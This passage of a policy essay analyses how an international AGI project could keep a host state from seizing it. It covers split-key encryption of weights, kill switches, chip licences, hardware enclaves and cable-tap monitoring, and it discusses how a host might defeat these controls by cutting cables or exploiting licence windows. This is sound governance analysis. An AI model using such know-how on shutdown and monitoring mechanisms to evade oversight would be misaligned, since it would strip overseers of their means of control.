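Under inspection, a great power avoids most of the difficulties of a joint project. It keeps its own models and machines, so a host has no common property to seize and no voting formula decides who may use a model. It does not have to hand its best work to a body in which its rival has more votes. The inspections could also be reciprocal, with China and the United States sending inspectors to each other's data centres.

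Hausenloy and colleagues object that checking a finished system is too late, because an advanced model might quickly gain dangerous abilities during training. Belfield's requirements for notice and risk assessment before training answer part of this objection, but inspectors would still have to judge abilities that nobody has seen. Countries under inspection could also keep racing each other. MacAskill and Brundage both want a single project far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. Separate national programmes under inspection could not do this unless their governments also agreed to slow down together.

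This disagreement bears on how the votes are divided. An excluded rival would fear a single project with a long lead most, so the stronger the argument for a monopoly, the more the rival needs a real power to block decisions. If Washington would never grant that power, inspection is a better offer than a 24% Chinese share that cannot block anything.

Inspection also has a neutrality problem. Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their AI rules. The United States and its allies dominate production of these chips, so to China the agreement would look like the existing American export controls with international approval. China might accept inspectors more readily if passing the inspections restored its right to buy chips, and if a board controlled by neither China nor the United States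 decided who had passed.

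## Shared data centres, split weights and kill switches: what can be taken out of the host's hands

A host state can ignore board votes, so MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, also tries to limit what the United States, the project's largest host, could take. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill proposes both the switches and the encryption because the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

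These safeguards are much less settled than the voting shares. MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". The draft treaty in his appendix fixes the division of compute but has no clause on kill switches or keys. It also doesn't list them among the major decisions, so the United States could probably settle the details alone with its 52% of the votes.

### What a host would have after seizing its share

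If the project has four times as much compute as the strongest developer outside it, a host that seized half of the machines would have twice as much as that developer, while one of four equal hosts would only draw level. To keep any single host from coming out ahead, a project with a fourfold lead therefore needs at least four equal hosts, and one with a tenfold lead needs at least ten. A larger lead gives the project more time to slow down at dangerous moments, but it also makes the project more worth seizing. At ten times, the larger scale that MacAskill suggests, even a host with a quarter of the machines would have two and a half times as much compute as the strongest outside developer.

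The computing power already in the host country matters too. Most of the sites listed in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, are in the United States, so Washington could add American companies' chips to the project's. A small neutral host would have few to add. But a state that had no advanced AI before would gain a lot by catching up with the leaders, provided it could find people to run the machines.

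Allies may also act together, so Beijing would count all the hosts in MacAskill's plan as one side. Two rival powers would care most about how the compute was divided between them. If each hosted 40% and a neutral state hosted 20%, the rivals would be equal, though either could take a 60 to 40 lead by capturing the neutral share. American consultants proposed the same kind of balance for atomic plants in 1946.

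Any fixed division of the machines would soon be out of date. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the American half of the project grew at that pace while the other half stood still, the American share would rise from a half to two thirds in about seven months. A treaty would therefore have to divide each expansion as well as the first set of machines.

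### Which neutral states could power a site

Epoch AI's estimates for November 2026 put the largest AI data centre now running at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon built it for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The next two, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, can draw about 946 and 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates exclude cooling, which adds roughly a fifth at sites run by the largest cloud companies. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at one site in Wisconsin in 2028.

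A project with four times the compute of a developer with one such site would need about 4 gigawatts to power similar chips. If four hosts shared the load equally, each would have to supply about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. Switzerland and Singapore each consume roughly 6 or 7 gigawatts on average, so hosting a quarter of the project would add nearly a fifth to either country's demand. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 might need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore could supply that without rebuilding its electricity system. Kazakhstan has a larger grid, but it has had to import power from Russia when it ran short.

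The Gulf states have cheap energy and land. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) puts the Middle East's data centre capacity at about 1 gigawatt, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 planned. Saudi Arabia's 2025 strategy aimed for about 1.5 gigawatts nationwide by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion*, though major Saudi companies have since announced larger plans.

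Beijing would have reason to doubt that a Gulf site was neutral. In July 2026 the US government let the two main Emirati computing companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that date they must apply to Washington unless they have become American companies, and the rule does not explain what that would involve. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is also a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status it shares only with India. Saudi Arabia buys its chips under a licence that Washington can revoke.

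### Training one model at several distant sites

Operators already combine data centres because a single location runs short of power and cooling, as *AI Factories* (2025) explains. Training one model across several sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results. Chips in the same hall do this after every small step, over very fast links. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their updates.

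*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the technical literature by Ansari (2026), reports that start-ups have used methods of this kind to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The leading models are far larger, and researchers whom Ansari cites are unsure whether these methods can keep up. A state project would probably do better than the start-ups, because governments could lay dedicated cables between their sites.

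But these methods leave a complete copy of the unfinished model at every site. Spreading the machines would therefore keep any one host from having most of the chips, but it would give every host the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends keeping the weights in a few places, under security that another party can check. Giving each site only part of the model would avoid full copies, but the sites would then have to communicate at every step, which the newer methods were designed to avoid.

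### Data centres as targets

Dispersal also affects what an enemy can destroy. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged infrastructure near a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). An article published by Georgia Tech describes the attacks as the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though with less certainty that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the Bahrain strike, alleging that the site had supplied intelligence to the American military. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM.

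A project with copies and machines in several countries could survive such an attack, but each new host brings its own enemies and adds another site to guard. Security consultants put advanced protection at up to 5% of a data centre's construction cost. Membership might protect a site better than fences. Iran had no stake in Amazon's machines, whereas a rival power that owned part of the project would lose its own property by bombing the project's data centres.

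### Immunity from the host's law

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks, has some of the strongest legal protections of any international body. Its 1930 charter makes its property, and the deposits others place with it, immune in peace and war from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation. Switzerland, its host, was a party to the founding agreement. These protections have worked against private creditors. When investors with unpaid claims on Argentina tried to reach reserves that its central bank kept at the BIS, the Swiss courts turned them away.

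The immunity of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) did not protect Czechoslovakia's gold. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak national bank instructed the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to an account for the German Reichsbank. The officials in Prague were acting under duress, but their order was formally valid and the BIS carried it out. Immunity was no help because nobody had seized anything from the BIS. An AI project with an inviolable data centre could lose its model in the same way if a director under pressure gave the order to copy it.

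Switzerland would also gain little by breaking its promise, because much of what the BIS owns is claims on other central banks or gold in their vaults. The host of a data centre could gain more, because the most valuable thing is in the building.

Estonia has applied a similar idea to computers. Cyberattacks in 2007 alarmed its government, which kept most of its records only in digital form. Estonia considered storing copies in its ordinary embassies, but they lacked suitable equipment, so in June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them in a data centre there, according to Mondaq's *Data Embassies*. Estonia owns and controls the servers, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without its approval. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, but there are few other examples.

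Luxembourg has no use for Estonia's land registry, the two countries are allies, and Estonia still has the originals at home. None of this would be true of an AI project's main site. The site would also be far larger, since a 1-gigawatt data centre would use more electricity than all of Luxembourg. Even a host that never entered the site could stop the machines by cutting the power.

Gulf governments and companies would like to host data centres under foreign law. G42 has been offering "digital embassies" to other governments, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). A Saudi draft law, not enacted as of January 2026, would give the guest state full autonomy under one model, while under others Saudi courts could assist the guest's courts. A distrustful power would want to avoid giving the host's judges any such role. If G42 became an American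 company to keep its supply of chips, its guests would also be exposed to American court orders.

No Gulf state has yet placed a data embassy of its own abroad. Jesse Marks, a consultant who advises on the region, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" to run sensitive work on another country's territory without letting the host see it. The host of an AI project would have an especially good reason to object, because it would bear the risk if a dangerous model escaped or an enemy bombed the site. It would want to know what was running there. Inspectors from several members, including the host, could partly address that concern without letting the host's police in.

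### Splitting a key among governments

A lock that six governments must open together needs a threshold scheme. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second posting of MacAskill's proposal, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

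In a small example, the key is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 4, and takes the line y = 7 + 4x. The members receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 11, 15 and 19. Together, the first and third members can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4 and the key is 11 − 4 = 7. The first member alone has only the 11, which fits a key of 7 with a slope of 4, a key of 5 with a slope of 6, and many other combinations. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share leaves every possible key equally likely.

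If unlocking the model requires six of the nine founders, the key is encoded in a curve that takes six points to determine, and each founder holds one point as its share. Any four founders can block this, because the other five hold too few shares. The United States has 52% of the votes but only one share, the same as New Zealand. If it seized the American sites, the other eight founders could still unlock a stored copy of the model and run it on their own machines, while the United States could not unlock one with its single share. That is a deterrent, provided that no decrypted copy was in American hands at the time.

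The American government could also press its allies for their shares. If each of the other eight founders independently had an even chance of giving in, the United States would get the five shares it needed about 36% of the time. Under an eight-of-nine rule it would need seven, and the chance would fall to 3.5%. But allies that depend on American protection would tend to yield or resist together, so the real chances could be much higher. An eight-of-nine rule would also let any two founders block everyone else, and the loss of two shares would lock the stored copies permanently.

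A rival outside the nine, such as China, holds no share, so it would have to rely on four American allies refusing on its behalf. The project could give China a veto by encrypting the weights twice, with one key split among the founders and the other held by China. China could then also withhold its key as a bargaining tactic, and the members would have to agree on what would happen if it did.

There is a precedent for sharing control of an important key. Since 2010 ICANN, the body that manages internet names, has protected the master key for the internet's address system in hardware that opens only when at least three of seven appointed people, drawn from several countries, use their smart cards together. This ceremony happens several times a year and works well. But the precedent is limited, because both facilities that store the key are in the United States and the key never needs to leave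 its small device.

### Protecting a model while it runs

Splitting the key protects a model while it is in storage. The chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so a model that serves users all day stays readable all day. A host could therefore wait until the founders had unlocked the model and then try to take it from the machines, at which point protection depends on the hardware.

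Some processors already have a "trusted execution environment", a walled-off area that handles data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including its owner. It can also prove to someone far away which program it is running. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has one, but Nvidia designed it to protect cloud customers from one another. In the studies Ansari reviewed, it did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, though Nvidia planned to add this later. Large models need many chips. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, recommends groups of 64 or more to run its Kimi K3, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

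That figure also means a host would need little hardware to use a stolen model on a modest scale. A 1-gigawatt data centre contains hundreds of thousands of chips, so even if nearly all of them were destroyed, the host could still run the model for a few officials.

In today's best systems, a flaw in any of dozens of components can expose a model's weights while they are in use, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). It proposes replacing those components with one single-purpose device that has as few outside connections as possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce a set of rules. It could encrypt the weights before they left the device, so only certain other devices could read them. The owner or a quorum of states could hold the power to change the rules. As Ansari describes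 the design, a sealed enclosure wipes its secrets if someone breaks in.

None of this could protect a project that started soon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of rules for defending against the most capable states, says engineers must design such features into a chip before it is made. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that protecting weights from the strongest states could take many years.

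Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, the principle behind the IAEA's seals on nuclear material. A state might defeat the protection on one chip in a laboratory, but doing the same to thousands would be too expensive. This is a good argument for limits on training, where cheating takes thousands of chips, but a much weaker one for protecting weights, because a single theft may yield the whole model and the tampering would be discovered only after the weights had been copied.

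### Who can press the switch

MacAskill's wording suggests that any founder's leader could trigger a kill switch alone. That makes seizure less attractive, since the host would have to stop all eight other governments from triggering it. It also raises the chance of a mistaken shutdown. If each of nine governments had an independent 2% chance a year of triggering the switch by mistake, at least one would do so in about 17% of years (1 − 0.98⁹). If two governments had to agree, the figure would fall to about 1.3%, even counting years in which two governments made mistakes at different times.

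A false alarm would matter less if the switch only paused the machines. A permanent switch could destroy chips worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, most of which Americans would have paid for. A Dutch prime minister would hesitate to use it during a crisis with the United States, which protects the Netherlands, and officials in Washington would know that.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. His alternative, which Lukas Finnveden suggested to him, is for each founder to own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would be a weaker check on the host. If ownership followed the founders' equity (52 to 15) at every site, the allies would own about 22% of the chips on American soil. A host that began with a twofold lead over outsiders would still lead by a factor of about 1.55 after the allies destroyed their chips.

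A host that seized a site could also cut its cables, which would block any command to stop. Designers therefore propose chips that stop or slow down unless they keep receiving licences, so a host that cut the cables would also cut off the licences. In the most detailed design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small blocks spread across each chip periodically require a new coded licence, and the chip fails when the licence runs out. In another, a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal speed.

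If a host seized the model just after a 30-day licence was renewed, it could use the model for almost a month. A one-day licence would shorten that period, but a broken cable or an outsider's cyberattack could then halt the whole project. The members must also decide who signs. If six of nine must sign each renewal, any four can shut the project down by not signing, which is more power than most of them have under MacAskill's voting rules.

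Sovereignty is the largest political obstacle to remote shutdown. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that another government could disable from abroad, and points out that the IAEA has never had the power to switch off a member's reactor. Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia about whether its chips can be shut down remotely. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a machine might help, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

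### What engineers have built so far

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Five of them are directly relevant to a shared project.

| Measure | What it would do for the project | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Confirm which machines are there | Deployable now |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Show that no host has moved its machines | Near-term |
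| Proof of which program a chip is running | Reveal undeclared work | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Stop machines whose licence has lapsed | Needs research |
| Joint approval before a training run | Prevent a host from training alone | Speculative |

The measures that would restrain a host are the least developed, and those closest to use mainly provide information. One of these is checking where chips are. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. By one estimate, a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

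Ansari found no prototype for joint approval. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, what happens when one government does not answer, or who chooses the signatories. ICANN routinely splits keys, but the unsolved part is enforcing a joint decision on thousands of chips while the host has them in its possession.

Rivals would also need to trust the equipment that checks the others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre without a processor that both sides trust. Taps on every cable into and out of the data centre record a short fingerprint of all the data that passes. An auditor can later pick a moment and demand the original data, which must match the fingerprint. A separate facility then examines the data without revealing their contents to the other side. The taps use glass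 fibre splitters that do no computation, and both sides contribute to any random numbers the system needs, so that neither can fix the result.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so a project could test the idea fairly cheaply. Their taps would address secret use of the machines and secret copying by cable, the two forms of cheating that a rival has most trouble detecting. The taps would not stop a host that openly seized the site and no longer cared about audits.

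### What the host would still have

Even if the host could not unlock the weights, it would still have the land, buildings, power supply and, unless the kill switches worked, the chips. It could use these to train a new model. A leading model takes months to train, according to Belfield, so losing the weights would delay a capable host but not stop it. During those months the other founders could keep using the model they had unlocked, and the host would have to expect sanctions or sabotage while it had gained little from the seizure.

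The host would also have people who know how to build the model. The companies that MacAskill's project might hire have most of their staff and managers in the United States. Foreign engineers might leave after a seizure, and some Americans might refuse to work, but cryptography can't stop the rest from using what they know. The project could divide the work among countries, as Urenco did, so that engineers at each site know only part of the process. That would also make it harder to combine their work in normal times.

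American law might help a president overcome a company's reluctance. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. These powers might let the government concentrate the country's AI chips in a single project of its own, though lawyers dispute whether a president could use the Act this way without Congress or the courts.

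The same safeguards would restrain a small neutral host much more than the United States. If the licences lapsed at a site in Switzerland, the chips there would be useless, and the Swiss would have few specialists to train a new model and no domestic supplier of replacement chips. The United States could order new chips from Nvidia, although factories in Taiwan would have to make most of the advanced ones.
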